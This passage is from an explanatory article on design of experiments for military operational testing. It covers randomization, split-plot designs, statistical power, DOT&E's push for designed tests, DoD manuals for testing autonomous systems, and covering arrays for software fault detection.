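The order of the runs also matters. DOT&E warns that if a crew fires all its short-range shots first and its long-range shots last, and improves with practice, the system will seem to perform better at long range than it really does. Putting the runs in random order makes it unlikely that practice, wear or changing weather will coincide with changes in any one factor. Most standard analyses depend on this. DOT&E's guidance for test plans, *Design of Experiments*, notes that standard designs assume a random order and asks programs to report any departure from it.

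*Replication*, or repeating a run with the same settings, shows how much the response varies by chance. The team has to set up each repeat afresh. Ten sonar readings from one pass over a mine count as one run, because they share the same route, water conditions and software start-up.

Testers can easily repeat runs more than they need to. In one round of trials of the Joint Chemical Agent Detector, a military gas alarm, the team repeated each setting 16 times and collected about 10,000 data points. According to DOT&E, the next round used six repeats and fewer than 1,000 data points and led to similar results, although by then the evaluators already knew how variable the detector was. Lillard and Freeman would nearly always use extra runs to test new conditions rather than repeat an old one. A factorial design already contains a form of repetition. In the undersea vehicle's 128 missions, for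 example, 64 take place at each level of every factor. A few true repeats are still useful because they measure random variation whether or not the model is correct.

If the team expects a particular disturbance, it can divide the runs into *blocks* and compare results within each. The 128 missions would take 64 days, and the water would warm over that time. The team could split the missions into eight blocks of 16, with each level of every factor appearing equally often in each block. A difference between blocks would then affect both levels of a factor equally. However, the differences between blocks become aliases of some interactions, preferably ones the team expects to be negligible.

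### Split-plot designs

Full randomization could double the length of the undersea team's test, which has sixteen missions at four sites. Suppose moving the ship and laying the dummy mines takes one day, and each mission takes half a day. Under full randomization, the team would have to take up the mines and lay them again before every mission, even if the next one were at the same site. The test would then take 24 days. Laying the mines once at each site and running four missions there would take 12 days.

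A plan like this is a *split-plot* design. Jones and Nachtsheim, in *Split-Plot Designs*, trace it to Fisher's farm trials. A farmer must irrigate a whole field the same way but can spread different fertilizers on parts of it. Each field is a whole plot, and each part with its own fertilizer is a subplot. The experimenter assigns irrigation to fields at random and then, separately, fertilizers to the parts of each field. For the undersea vehicle, the sites are the whole plots and the missions are the subplots. Jones and Nachtsheim also repeat a remark, attributed to the statistician Cuthbert Daniel, that all industrial experiments are split-plot experiments. Military experiments often are too. For example, *Split Plot Design of Experiments*, from STAT COE, a Defense Department center for test statistics, deals with the same mortar mounted on two vehicles. Switching vehicles after every round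 would be impractical.

The analysis needs two sources of random variation, one between sites and one between missions at the same site. The team has to judge the effects of depth and seabed against the differences between sites, and the effect of search speed against the differences between missions. Jones and Nachtsheim show what can happen otherwise. In their example, engineers heated steel bars in a furnace six times, twice at each of three temperatures, with four differently coated bars in each batch, and measured corrosion. These are the p-values from the same 24 results:

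| Effect | Split-plot analysis | Analysis that ignores the batches |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| Coating | 0.002 | 0.386 |
| Temperature × coating | 0.024 | 0.852 |

With the usual cutoff of 0.05, ignoring the batches reverses all three conclusions. The engineers would have adjusted the furnace and neglected the coating.

Another weakness of the twelve-day plan is that each combination of depth and seabed occurs at only one site. If the vehicle does badly at the deep, rocky site, the team cannot tell whether the cause was depth and rock or something peculiar to that bay. Running two missions at each of eight sites, with two sites for each combination, would take 16 days and give the team a rough estimate of how much sites of the same kind differ.

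### Confidence and power

Before a test, the team can calculate how likely the test is to lead to the right conclusion. *Confidence* is the probability of finding no effect when none exists. *Power* is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size if it exists. Neither is the probability that the vehicle works. A power figure means little without its effect size, which should be a difference large enough to matter in a mission. DOT&E now expects programs to report both confidence and power.

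Power increases with the number of runs and the size of the effect, and falls as random variation or the required confidence increases. It also depends on how many runs each level of a factor gets. DOT&E calculated that, for two-level factors, a 32-run test of a Navy shipboard computer network had 93% power to detect an effect as large as the random variation. For a four-level factor, power was 60%, because each level had only eight runs.

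A single power figure for a whole test can be misleading. Test planners for the Remote Minehunting System, an unmanned vehicle that towed a sonar, expected 112 chances to detect a mine. According to DOT&E, this gave 93% power to detect a difference of ten percentage points between the overall detection rate and a required value. The power to detect a difference of the same size between the detection rates for seabed and moored mines was only 56%, although a commander would want to know about such a difference.

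Many military tests use 80% confidence instead of the 95% common in science because it needs fewer runs, but it also produces more false alarms. The undersea team would test 55 effects (10 main effects and 45 interactions). If none of them were real, the team should still expect about 11 to appear significant at 80% confidence and about 3 at 95%. A team working at 80% needs to treat isolated findings as leads for further testing.

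### The cost of pass/fail responses

Suppose the vehicle completes 90% of its missions in calm water and the team wants to know whether this drops to 70% in rough water. The approximate number of runs needed in each condition is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The success rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.9 and 0.7. The value z₁ comes from the normal distribution and depends on the required confidence. It is 1.96 for 95% and 1.28 for 80%, when the team is looking for a change in either direction. The value z₂ depends on the required power and is 0.84 for 80%. At 95% confidence, this gives:

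n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.2² = 58.8

The team needs about 60 missions in each condition, or 120 in all. At 80% confidence it needs about 34 in each.

The 128-run fraction has 64 missions at each level of every factor, so it meets the stricter requirement for all ten factors at once, with about 83% power. Interactions are harder to detect. If the success rate is 90% in three of the four combinations of two factors and 70% when both are at their difficult levels, the same 128 missions give about a 37% chance of detecting the interaction at 95% confidence.

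Suppose instead that a mission passes when the vehicle detects a mine within a time limit. Recording the detection time, like recording the battery charge on return, preserves the margin that a pass/fail score discards, so the team needs fewer runs. For a continuous response such as this, the number of runs in each condition is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² × (σ/d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times vary under fixed conditions, and d is the change in the average that the team wants to detect. If the times follow a normal distribution, a fall in success from 90% to 70% means the average has moved 0.76 standard deviations closer to the limit. At 95% confidence, detecting that change takes about 28 missions in each condition, compared with about 60 for pass/fail. At 80% confidence, it takes about 16 instead of 34. Lillard and Freeman put the reduction in missions at 50%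 or more, which agrees with this calculation. They also say the tracking test could have used a fraction of its 168 trials if the team had been able to measure accurately how long the system held each target.

DOT&E recommends the same substitution elsewhere, such as measuring miss distance instead of hit or miss, and time to alarm instead of whether a gas detector sounded within a minute. It also warns that data that are convenient to collect may not be valid. Detection time is a good substitute for success only if missions fail because detection is slow. If the vehicle's software sometimes crashes, the detection times from the remaining missions may look excellent but would not reflect the crashes. A trial that ends before the vehicle finds the mine has no detection time. Dropping that trial would make the vehicle look faster than it is, so the analyst should record that detection took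 longer than the trial and use a method for such *censored* data.

### What the estimates support

After 128 missions, the undersea team could report the average share of mines found across the envelope and how much each factor and pair of factors changes it, all with margins of error. It could also predict average performance in any of the 1,024 combinations, including the 896 it never tried. These predictions are reliable only if interactions among three or more factors are negligible and performance changes steadily between the tested settings, which is doubtful for software that contains a neural network.

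The overall average also gives every combination equal weight. Half the test missions take place in rough water. If the navy expects rough water on one day in ten, the team has to reweight the model's predictions before estimating how many mines the vehicle will find in a typical month.

None of these results would establish that the vehicle works in every combination. The 128-run fraction includes every combination of any four factors eight times, so a fault that always appears with four particular settings would show up. A fault that depends on all ten settings has a seven in eight chance of being among the combinations the team skipped. Even if 22 of the 1,024 combinations always caused a failure, a random sample of 128 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

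The analysis can also hide a failure that the team observed. One failed mission among 128 changes each estimated main effect by less than two percentage points, well within the margin of error, so the regression will treat it as random variation. Engineers still need to check that mission's logs and repeat the mission with the same settings, because if the vehicle fails again, the cause is probably not chance.

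## The Pentagon test office's campaign for designed operational tests

In the 1990s, about seventy years after Fisher developed his methods, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed how the military used statistics to test weapons. Its 1998 study, *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*, concluded that the military was missing much of what modern statistics offered. *Report on the Test Science Roadmap* (Warner, 2013) lists its main recommendations, which were that the services' test agencies use experimental design more, give a confidence interval with every estimate of performance, and pay more attention to the statistical models behind their reliability figures. But according to Warner, who was DOT&E's science adviser, the Defense Department had no guidance or requirement to use statistical techniques in testing before 2010.

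In February 2009, technical staff from the agencies met DOT&E and two experts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agencies' commanders and the Director then signed an agreement, DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation*, which endorsed designed experiments for developmental and operational testing. Under it, planners were to start early, put the two groups of testers on one team, and use the results of each stage to plan the next. The signatories wrote that the approach "will not necessarily reduce the scope of resources" that an adequate test needs.

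Michael Gilmore, a nuclear engineer who had worked at the Congressional Budget Office, became Director that September. He could enforce the agreement through his power to approve test plans.

### What a test plan had to contain

In October 2010 Gilmore told the agencies what he would look for when he reviewed their plans. DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010) lists five elements:

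- a goal for the experiment, which should concern success in the whole mission under realistic conditions
- numerical measures of effectiveness in the mission and of suitability, meaning how well troops can operate and maintain the system in the field
- the factors that affect those measures, with a plan that covers their levels broadly but concentrates on the most important factors
- a method for varying the factors across both developmental and operational testing
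- statistical power and confidence, for the responses where these make sense.

For the undersea vehicle, the goal would be to find out how well it locates mines and returns across its whole envelope. Measures would include the share of mines found and the remaining battery charge. The fourth element could save time at sea. If developmental testers found that search speed made no difference, operational testers could hold it constant and use their runs to study currents and clutter.

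The second element led DOT&E into arguments about the requirements that the services write for new weapons. Warner describes a ground combat vehicle whose key requirements were to seat nine passengers, fit in a C-130 transport aircraft and carry a particular radio, all of which a passenger van could have met. DOT&E pressed for measures such as whether a unit with the vehicle did better in mock battles.

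### The 2013 memos and the meaning of "adequate"

By June 2013 all the agencies were using designed tests to some degree, but Gilmore thought the Navy's agency had misunderstood their purpose. In DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), he listed eight corrections for its commander and set a 60-day deadline for a response.

Gilmore's main complaint was that the agency sized nearly every test only to determine whether average performance across all conditions met a required value. He considered such an average meaningless in most cases. A system that always fails in one environment and always succeeds in another averages 50%, which doesn't describe its performance in either.

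The planners also took their test conditions from requirements documents that were narrower than the missions. They proposed to test the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, which defends ships, mostly against single incoming targets, although the Navy also uses it against raids of two or more missiles. For an amphibious ship, they planned to record the angle at which threats arrived but not to control it. The angle could matter because the ship's guns are not arranged symmetrically, and the testers could have controlled it because they were steering the targets remotely.

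The worst example was a test of the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, a guided rocket. Crews fired all the low-altitude shots at short range and all the high-altitude shots at long range. Performance differed between the two groups, but analysts could not tell whether altitude or range was the main cause.

A month later Gilmore wrote to all the agencies about what makes a test adequate. According to DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), a good design has enough runs, in the right parts of the operational envelope, to answer the test's questions. The power to detect a change in the overall average depends on the number of runs but not on where in the envelope they fall. A team that ran all 128 undersea missions in one calm, sandy bay would report the same power for the average as a team that spread them over all ten factors, if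 random variation were the same.

DOT&E therefore wanted to see the power to detect each factor's effect, along with other measures that planners can calculate before a test. One is the *variance inflation factor* (VIF), which shows how much precision is lost when factors change together. For a plan with two factors whose settings have a correlation of r, it is:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

If the factors vary independently, r is 0 and the VIF is 1. If r is 0.9, the VIF is about 5.3, slightly above the limit of 5 that DOT&E suggested as a rule of thumb. The margin of error for each effect is then about 2.3 times (√5.3) as wide as with independent factors. In the rocket test, if altitude and range had two levels each, r was 1 and the formula divides by zero, so more shots in the same pattern could not have separated the two effects.

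Gilmore considered all these calculations less important than the choice of responses, factors, levels and statistical model, which he described as hard to quantify. He thought covering arrays were suitable for finding faults in deterministic software but, in most cases, not for describing performance across an envelope, because they have little power to detect differences between conditions. He advised against operational tests made up only of the hardest cases, because they may expose a problem without showing its cause. He also warned that design of experiments provides no "magical" way to predict performance in untested regions.

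### The Roadmap and two of its cases

Warner's July 2013 report described the Test Science Roadmap, a two-year effort to give the agencies the training, guidance and staff for this kind of testing. It also showed why the Navy might have struggled. In September 2012 the Navy's test agency had no civilian employee with a degree in mathematics or statistics and none with a doctorate, although it hired contractors to help. The agency had 297 people for 244 programs, while the Army's had 934 for 94. The staffing gap was smaller than these figures suggest, because the Navy also drew on more than 600 people in squadrons outside the agency.

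The Roadmap included over twenty case studies and examples. One looked back at developmental tests of the SPY-1D, a naval radar, against low-flying targets that were hard to detect near a coast. The original testers changed one factor at a time and repeated each set of conditions 10 to 20 times so that they could judge each set separately, which took 2,880 test points. Warner reports that a designed test with a regression model would have needed a tenth as many runs, or about 288, because every run helps to estimate every effect. This estimate depends on the regression model describing the radar well, and nobody ran the smaller test to check it.

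In another case, testers used a designed experiment in the field to compare a new version of the Apache attack helicopter, Block III, with the older Block II. DOT&E lists four factors with two levels each:

| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | Block III | Block II |
| Support from an unmanned aircraft | Yes | No |
| Light | Day | Night |
| Mission | Attack | Reconnaissance |

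The planners expected to fit about 30 missions into one training rotation, slightly fewer than two for each of the 16 combinations. They gave each mission a score instead of marking it pass or fail. The type and skill of the opposing force stayed constant, while weather, fatigue and differences between pilots added random variation.

The testers found that expecting Apache pilots to control an unmanned aircraft could make the mission less likely to succeed. A test of the control link alone could have shown that the link worked but missed this effect on the crew. But Warner describes the data as very noisy, so the test was better at revealing the problem than at measuring its size.

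Warner also identified two continuing faults. Some teams planned a good test but failed to produce the planned conditions in the field. Others ran a good test but reported only an average, which Lillard and Freeman also criticized. A DOT&E training example shows how misleading an average can be. Virginia-class submarines seemed to detect mines less often in a follow-on test than in their initial operational test, but the second minefield contained a different mix of mines. When analysts separated the results by type of mine, they found no significant change in the performance of the sonar array under test.

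### Realism and control

Fixing the conditions of an operational test in advance often does not dictate what the troops do. The Apache matrix determined whether a crew flew by day or night and whether it was to attack or scout, but the matrix did not prescribe how the crew fought. A skeptic can argue that a planned matrix makes a test artificial, because an operational test should resemble combat and nobody in combat sets the light, the range and the size of the enemy force from a table. That argument assumes that fixing these conditions also fixes the troops' actions.

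In his 2011 article *Rigor and Objectivity in T&E*, Gilmore listed testing during military exercises among the "worst practices" he had seen. Exercises are realistic, but their organizers plan them for other purposes and may barely use the system under test. In one exercise, testers of the Common Aviation Command and Control System collected no data on one of its primary missions.

Testers of the P-8A, a crewed patrol aircraft, could collect data only during fleet training exercises, so analysts used experimental design to decide which conditions those exercises had to include. They found that the test needed more torpedo drops, which planners obtained by sharing the resources of a separate torpedo test program. According to Warner, the resulting test was statistically adequate and cost the Navy nothing extra.

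The objection is stronger when a condition arises from the fighting itself. If an enemy commander would normally decide when to jam a radio link, a fixed jamming schedule removes that decision from the test. Leaving the decision to the commander is more realistic, but the test team must then accept whatever mix of conditions results.

### Power as a box to tick

Another objection is that a plan can have high calculated power and still produce poor data, so a rule that demands power encourages teams to produce the number and stop thinking about the test. Gilmore's own examples support the claim that high power does not guarantee good data. The Navy's Improved Point Detection System, a shipboard gas alarm, had a designed test with predicted power close to 90% for some factors. Afterwards, the analysts could not attempt to model its performance across conditions and had to use simple detection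 rates instead.

The planners had treated some continuous factors as categorical. They had also tested different gases over different ranges of temperature and humidity, which made the gases hard to compare. The power calculation could not reveal these mistakes because it was based on the planners' own description of the factors. A similar design for the Joint Chemical Agent Detector described the factors correctly, and analysts could use it to predict the detector's performance across its whole operating envelope.

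Rules of thumb about test length can also hide low power. Many reliability testers ran a system for three times its required average time between failures. With no more than one failure, they could then claim with 80% confidence that the system met the requirement. Gilmore objected that the rule ignores how likely a good system is to fail the test. If failures occur at a constant average rate and a system should average m failures during the test, its chance of passing is:

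P(0 or 1 failure) = e⁻ᵐ(1 + m)

| True time between failures | Expected failures, m | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the requirement | 3 | 20% |
| Twice the requirement | 1.5 | 56% |
| Four times the requirement | 0.75 | 83% |

A system twice as reliable as required would therefore fail the test almost half the time. Gilmore called the chance of seeing only one failure "near zero" unless a system was four to five times as reliable as required. That overstates the problem for a test of this length, but he was right that good systems have a poor chance of passing under this rule.

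Some testers had a different objection to power calculations, that nobody knows beforehand how much the results will vary. If the true standard deviation of a continuous response is 1.5 times the estimate, the team needs 2.25 times as many runs as planned. DOT&E replied that planners can estimate the variation from older systems, simulations and engineering judgment, and correct the estimate after each phase of testing. This is a good answer for a new version of an old missile, but it is less convincing for a new kind of autonomous vehicle, which has no close predecessor. Planners must then rely more on early trials to estimate the variation.

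### The cost of more conditions

The objection about cost appeared in the Navy agency's manual for test directors, which DOT&E quoted as warning that adding conditions unnecessarily "can exponentially grow the size of the test". This is true if planners test every combination of conditions. Gilmore answered that most other designs avoid this growth because planners can spread the same runs over more conditions. One Roadmap study of an air-to-ground missile reduced 1,080 possible targeting conditions to a test of 68 shots. In a plan for new F-15 fighter software, a set of twelve designs needed about 10% less testing than the earlier plan.

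He also argued that removing a condition saves little. In a designed test, the runs in each condition help measure the random variation in all of them. If the P-8A's planners dropped one environment, they would need to move its runs to the others or accept less precise results everywhere.

The Navy still had a point about factors whose levels are separate categories. The test of its shipboard network, for example, had much less power for a four-level factor than for a two-level one, and closing the gap would have required more runs. Gilmore's reply works best for continuous factors, where a few well-spaced settings can describe the whole range. A new condition can also be expensive without adding runs, for instance if it requires a different site or a new kind of target.

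The evidence that designed tests save money is limited. Much of it comes from comparisons on paper, which DOT&E collected while it was promoting the method, and the older tests in those comparisons were sometimes very wasteful. The claim in the 2009 agreement is still safer. A designed test gets more information from a given number of runs, but an adequate one may still need more runs than a program had planned to buy.

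### Who makes the judgment

The 2010 guidance gave operators and engineers responsibility for setting the questions, factors and levels, and DOT&E taught its staff that statistical analysis is only one input to a decision about effectiveness. Both points address a worry that experienced officers might reasonably have, that a formula would replace their judgment of whether a weapon is fit for combat. Warner also wanted test agencies to keep recruiting officers with recent operational experience and thought career acquisition officers were less suitable.

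The campaign did restrict judgments about whether a test was sufficient. An officer could no longer declare a test sufficient without explaining what it could detect, and a service could no longer limit the test to the conditions in its own requirements document if its forces would use the system elsewhere. This moved some authority from the services to DOT&E, so part of the disagreement was about who would decide what counted as enough testing.

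### Current policy and autonomous systems

Gilmore was still arguing for these methods in April 2016, when he gave the opening address at a workshop for military and NASA testers. His spokesman told Inside Defense (2016) that the methods let testers know before a test which questions they will be able to answer with its data.

The Department of Defense (DoD) has since written a broader version of the idea into policy. DoD Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires testers to write their plans using applied mathematics, statistics or related scientific methods. It lists design of experiments as one example, along with statistical inference and big data analytics, so a program could comply by using another method. It also encourages planners to update their tests as results arrive by using Bayesian methods, which combine earlier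 evidence with new data.

The instruction is stricter about approval, and programs under DOT&E's oversight cannot begin operational testing until the office has approved the adequacy of the plan and the resources for it. If the team loses required data, the test remains incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. A companion manual from DoD (2024) explains how to write the operational part of a program's overall test plan.

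Developmental testers have their own version of the campaign, called *scientific test and analysis techniques* (STAT). It began in January 2012 with a seven-year plan that also created the STAT center to advise an initial twenty programs. In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, DoD (2025) recommends these techniques alongside others, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the system's behavior while it operates. The guidebook offers advice on developmental testing, so it does not replace DOT&E's approval of operational tests.

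DOT&E's rules for these systems are in Manual 5000.101, approved in December 2024. The manual, DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), shares its main title with the instruction but covers only AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to define the operational space, collect evidence, and explain why they expect the system to perform as claimed "across the full space". They must also set aside test data that the developers never see.

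The manual applies the idea of adequacy to test data as well as test runs. It suggests that testers measure how much their test data differ from the system's training data, and whether the test data contain the same interactions between features as the real environment. For example, if the undersea vehicle will meet rocks in murky water in service, test images that show many rocks and many murky scenes, but never the two together, would fail the second check. The manual sets no passing score for either measure and leaves each test agency to define its own criteria.

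The manual gives combinatorial testing, which uses covering arrays, as an example of a suitable scientific method. Eleven years earlier, Gilmore had considered covering arrays unsuitable for most operational tests. The two positions are compatible if testers use covering arrays to look for faulty combinations in software and use other designs to measure performance.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train software on examples with known answers. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. If a drone learned to maneuver by practicing in millions of simulated flights, the manual would not cover its maneuvering software, but the general requirement for an adequate test would still apply to the drone.

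DOT&E said in its fiscal year 2024 annual report that it had worked with the maritime autonomy community on test methods and the facilities needed for such tests. The office now restricts its annual reports, so the public can no longer use them to see how it applies its standard to particular programs.

The 2025 staff cut also left the office with far fewer people to apply that standard. It now oversees fewer programs, but the number per authorized civilian position has risen from about two to nearly four.

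The loss of staff probably matters most for the parts of a plan that Gilmore ranked first. Software can calculate power in seconds, but only someone who understands both the system and the statistics, and who reads the plan closely, will notice that the planners left out an important factor, treated a continuous one as a category, or chose a response that has little to do with the mission.

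## Covering arrays for interacting conditions

Gilmore accepted covering arrays for finding faults in deterministic software, where the same inputs always produce the same result, so one run with the triggering conditions is enough to expose a fault.

### Definition and a ten-factor example

A covering array has one row for each run and one column for each factor. The standard notation is CA(N; t, k, v), where N is the number of runs, k is the number of factors, v is the number of levels of each factor, and t is the array's *strength*. For any t columns, each of the vᵗ possible combinations of levels must appear in at least one row.

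The truck's four-run plan for load, road and light passes this check for t = 2. Empty and full loads each occur on dry and wet roads, and every load and road surface occurs both by day and at night. The team drew the wrong conclusion about darkness because the plan could not separate the effect of darkness from an interaction. But if the team only wants to find a fault that one or two conditions trigger, the four runs are as good as all eight combinations.

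The undersea vehicle has ten two-level factors. In the array below, 0 stands for each factor's first level in the earlier list (such as 20 meters, flat sand or calm) and 1 for its second (such as 80 meters, rock or rough).

| Run | Depth | Seabed | Current | Sea state | Clutter | Traffic | Jamming | Second vehicle | Speed | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
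| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns contain all four pairs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. For sea state and jamming, runs 1 to 4 give 00, 10, 01 and 11. Run 1 is all 0s, so it gives 00 for every pair of columns. Each column has a 1 in exactly three of the other five runs, so any two columns must both have a 1 in at least one run, which gives 11. No two columns have their 1s in the same three runs, so each has a 1 in some run where the other has a 0, which gives 01 and 10.

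These six missions would take three days at sea, compared with 512 days for all 1,024 combinations. Each of the 45 pairs of factors has four combinations of settings, or 180 in all, and each mission tests 45 of them. Triples need more runs because each of the 120 groups of three factors has eight combinations, or 960 in all. *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, a set of slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes an array that covers all 960 in 13 runs (Kuhn, 2016). Those missions would take a week.

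A covering array is a poor basis for estimating effects. Estimating an average and ten main effects takes at least 11 different runs, but the undersea team's array has only six, and the settings of different factors are correlated. A standard factorial fraction contains each combination equally often, which makes the estimates precise but takes more runs. The 128-run fraction for ten factors is also a covering array of strength four, but Kuhn's array covers every combination of settings for any four of 34 on-off switches in only 85 runs.

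### Why the number of runs grows slowly with factors but quickly with levels

A run with random settings contains a particular combination of t levels with probability 1/vᵗ. The number of such combinations is C(k, t) × vᵗ, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. After N random runs, the expected number of combinations still missing is:

C(k, t) × vᵗ × (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ

If this average is below 1, some list of N runs must cover every combination. For triples of two-level factors, the average first falls below 1 at 52 runs for 10 factors, 69 for 20 and 85 for 40. Each doubling of the number of factors adds only 16 or 17 runs, so the number of runs grows logarithmically. Carefully constructed arrays need far fewer runs (13 instead of 52 for ten factors), but Kuhn gives the same growth pattern, with run counts proportional to vᵗ log k.

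Extra levels require many more runs. Covering every combination of t factors with v levels each takes at least vᵗ runs. If every factor had four levels instead of two, covering all triples would take at least 64 runs, and covering all groups of six would take at least 4,096.

When factors have different numbers of levels, the ones with the most levels set the minimum size of a covering array. Kuhn gives array sizes for a software module from TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft. Seven of the module's twelve inputs have two values, two have three, one has four and two have ten, which makes 460,800 possible combinations.

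| Strength | Smallest possible number of runs | Runs in the generated array |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 10 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 1,200 | 1,363 |
| 5 | 10 × 10 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 3,600 | 4,226 |
| 6 | 10 × 10 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 7,200 | 10,941 |

The minimum in the middle column is a product, and the generated arrays come close to it. If the testers could describe each ten-value input with five values, the minimum would fall by three quarters at every strength. A simulator can make ten thousand runs, but a team at sea will rarely be able to test beyond strength two or three.

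### How IPOG builds an array

Finding the smallest possible array is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Practical programs therefore generate arrays that are small but not necessarily the smallest. *IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, describes a widely used method that adds one factor at a time.

The example below adapts one from NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, replacing the letters with the undersea vehicle's conditions. The aim is to cover all pairs for sea state, traffic and jamming, which has three levels.

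| Run | Sea state | Traffic | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | None | Off |
| 2 | Calm | Busy | Intermittent |
| 3 | Rough | None | Continuous |
| 4 | Rough | Busy | Off |
| 5 | Rough | None | Intermittent |
| 6 | Calm | Busy | Continuous |

The program first lists all four combinations of sea state and traffic, which fill the first two columns of runs 1 to 4. It then gives each run the jamming level that covers the most missing pairs, a step Lei and colleagues call *horizontal growth*. In run 4 it chooses "off", which adds two new pairs (rough with off, and busy with off), while either other level would add only one. Four pairs are still missing after this step, so the program adds runs 5 and 6 to cover them, which is called *vertical growth*. It repeats both steps for each further factor. If any level would do in a cell of a new run, the program leaves the cell blank and uses it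 later for a combination that is still missing.

The team also has to exclude impossible combinations, such as solid ice cover with a satellite fix. Deleting the runs that contain them from a finished array can leave other pairs untested, because each run in a ten-factor test also contains 44 other pairs, some of which may appear nowhere else. A program that accepts constraints removes the impossible pair from its list of targets and checks each run against the constraints as it builds it. If one rule states that a fix requires surfacing and another that surfacing requires open water, the program has to infer that ice and a fix cannot occur together, or it will search for a run that cannot exist. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* credits constraint handling with making the method practical for industry. NIST's free program ACTS generates arrays up to strength six.

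### How many conditions a failure needs

An array of strength t guarantees only that the tests will trigger faults that need t or fewer conditions, so the team has to judge how many conditions a fault might need. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, proposed basing this judgment on past failures of similar systems. They counted how many conditions had to occur together to cause each failure. If a microwave oven fails only on high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two.

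They analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores scientific data, and compared them with earlier counts for recalled medical devices and for the web browser and web server that Kuhn and Reilly (2002) studied. The table shows the cumulative share of failures. The NASA figures come from Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, and the server figures come from LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*.

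| System | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 65% | 97% | 97–99% |
| NASA data system | 67% | 93% | 98% |
| Web server | about 40% | about 70% | almost 90% |

The most complex medical failure needed four conditions, and no browser or server failure needed more than six. Later counts covered network security software, databases and other systems. In *Combinatorial testing*, NIST reports that nobody has found a failure that needs more than six. NIST calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. A single condition can still cause a serious failure. Kuhn and colleagues cite the USS Yorktown, a Navy cruiser, where a zero in one database field crashed the network and disabled the ship.

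The figures support testing beyond pairs. Pairwise tests would have missed about 30% of the server failures, and the NIST guide puts the share usually missed at 10% to 40% or more. The upper limit of six is less certain. The medical study could count conditions in only 109 of 342 recalls, and failures that need many conditions are harder to reproduce, so they may be more common among the other 233. The browser and server study, by contrast, probably overstates the number of conditions needed, because the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary. A failure that needs seven rare settings might also be missing from the records because no user has met it yet. An early NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, described the evidence as "certainly not conclusive".

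Kuhn offers a partial explanation for the pattern. Programs choose between paths with statements such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300". He examined 7,685 such expressions in aircraft software and found that the number of conditions in each followed much the same distribution as faults in little-tested software.

Experiments with known failures give more direct evidence. NIST had 36,626 tests of how web browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, covering every combination of the chosen values. According to Kuhn, an array of strength four with 1,818 tests found all 72 known failures, while arrays of strength two and three each found 27, missing 45.

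Kuhn describes another experiment, in which covering arrays were only slightly better than random testing at finding settings that made a simulated computer network lock up. An array of 752 runs found 14 such settings, while the same number of random runs found 10 to 13 on average. With 161 runs, random testing did about as well as the array. Between 1% and 2% of random runs locked up, so these faults were common enough to find by chance. An array helps more when only one particular combination causes the fault.

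### Does the rule hold for autonomous vehicles?

NIST's statements differ on whether the interaction rule holds for autonomous systems. Its *Autonomous Systems* page applies the rule to driverless vehicles and concludes that testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can provide high assurance. But *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) lists whether the rule holds as a research question. Kuhn's position fits the evidence better because the main failure counts come from conventional software.

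The closest early case is the Remote Agent, which planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. As Kuhn and colleagues report, tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the flaws that made it produce a wrong plan or no plan, but only about half of the flaws in its engine and interfaces. Nobody determined how many conditions had to combine to trigger the remaining flaws. The Remote Agent was an expert system, so these results are weak evidence about neural networks.

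A 2023 study by Klück and colleagues, quoted on NIST's page, used car simulations to compare covering arrays with random and search-based testing of automated driving systems. Arrays of strength three found every type of fault on the researchers' list, and the other methods did not do so in every experiment. This is a good reason to use arrays on a vehicle, but some driving faults may still need more than three conditions to trigger them.

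The rule also becomes vague for cameras and sonar, because the number of conditions depends on how someone describes the scene. In conventional software, the program's inputs largely determine what counts as a condition. NIST's page attributes a fatal crash to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Kuhn's 2023 slides describe a camera's failure to recognize a white truck against a bright sky as a two-factor failure. If the angle mattered, testing every truck color against every sky could still miss the fault.

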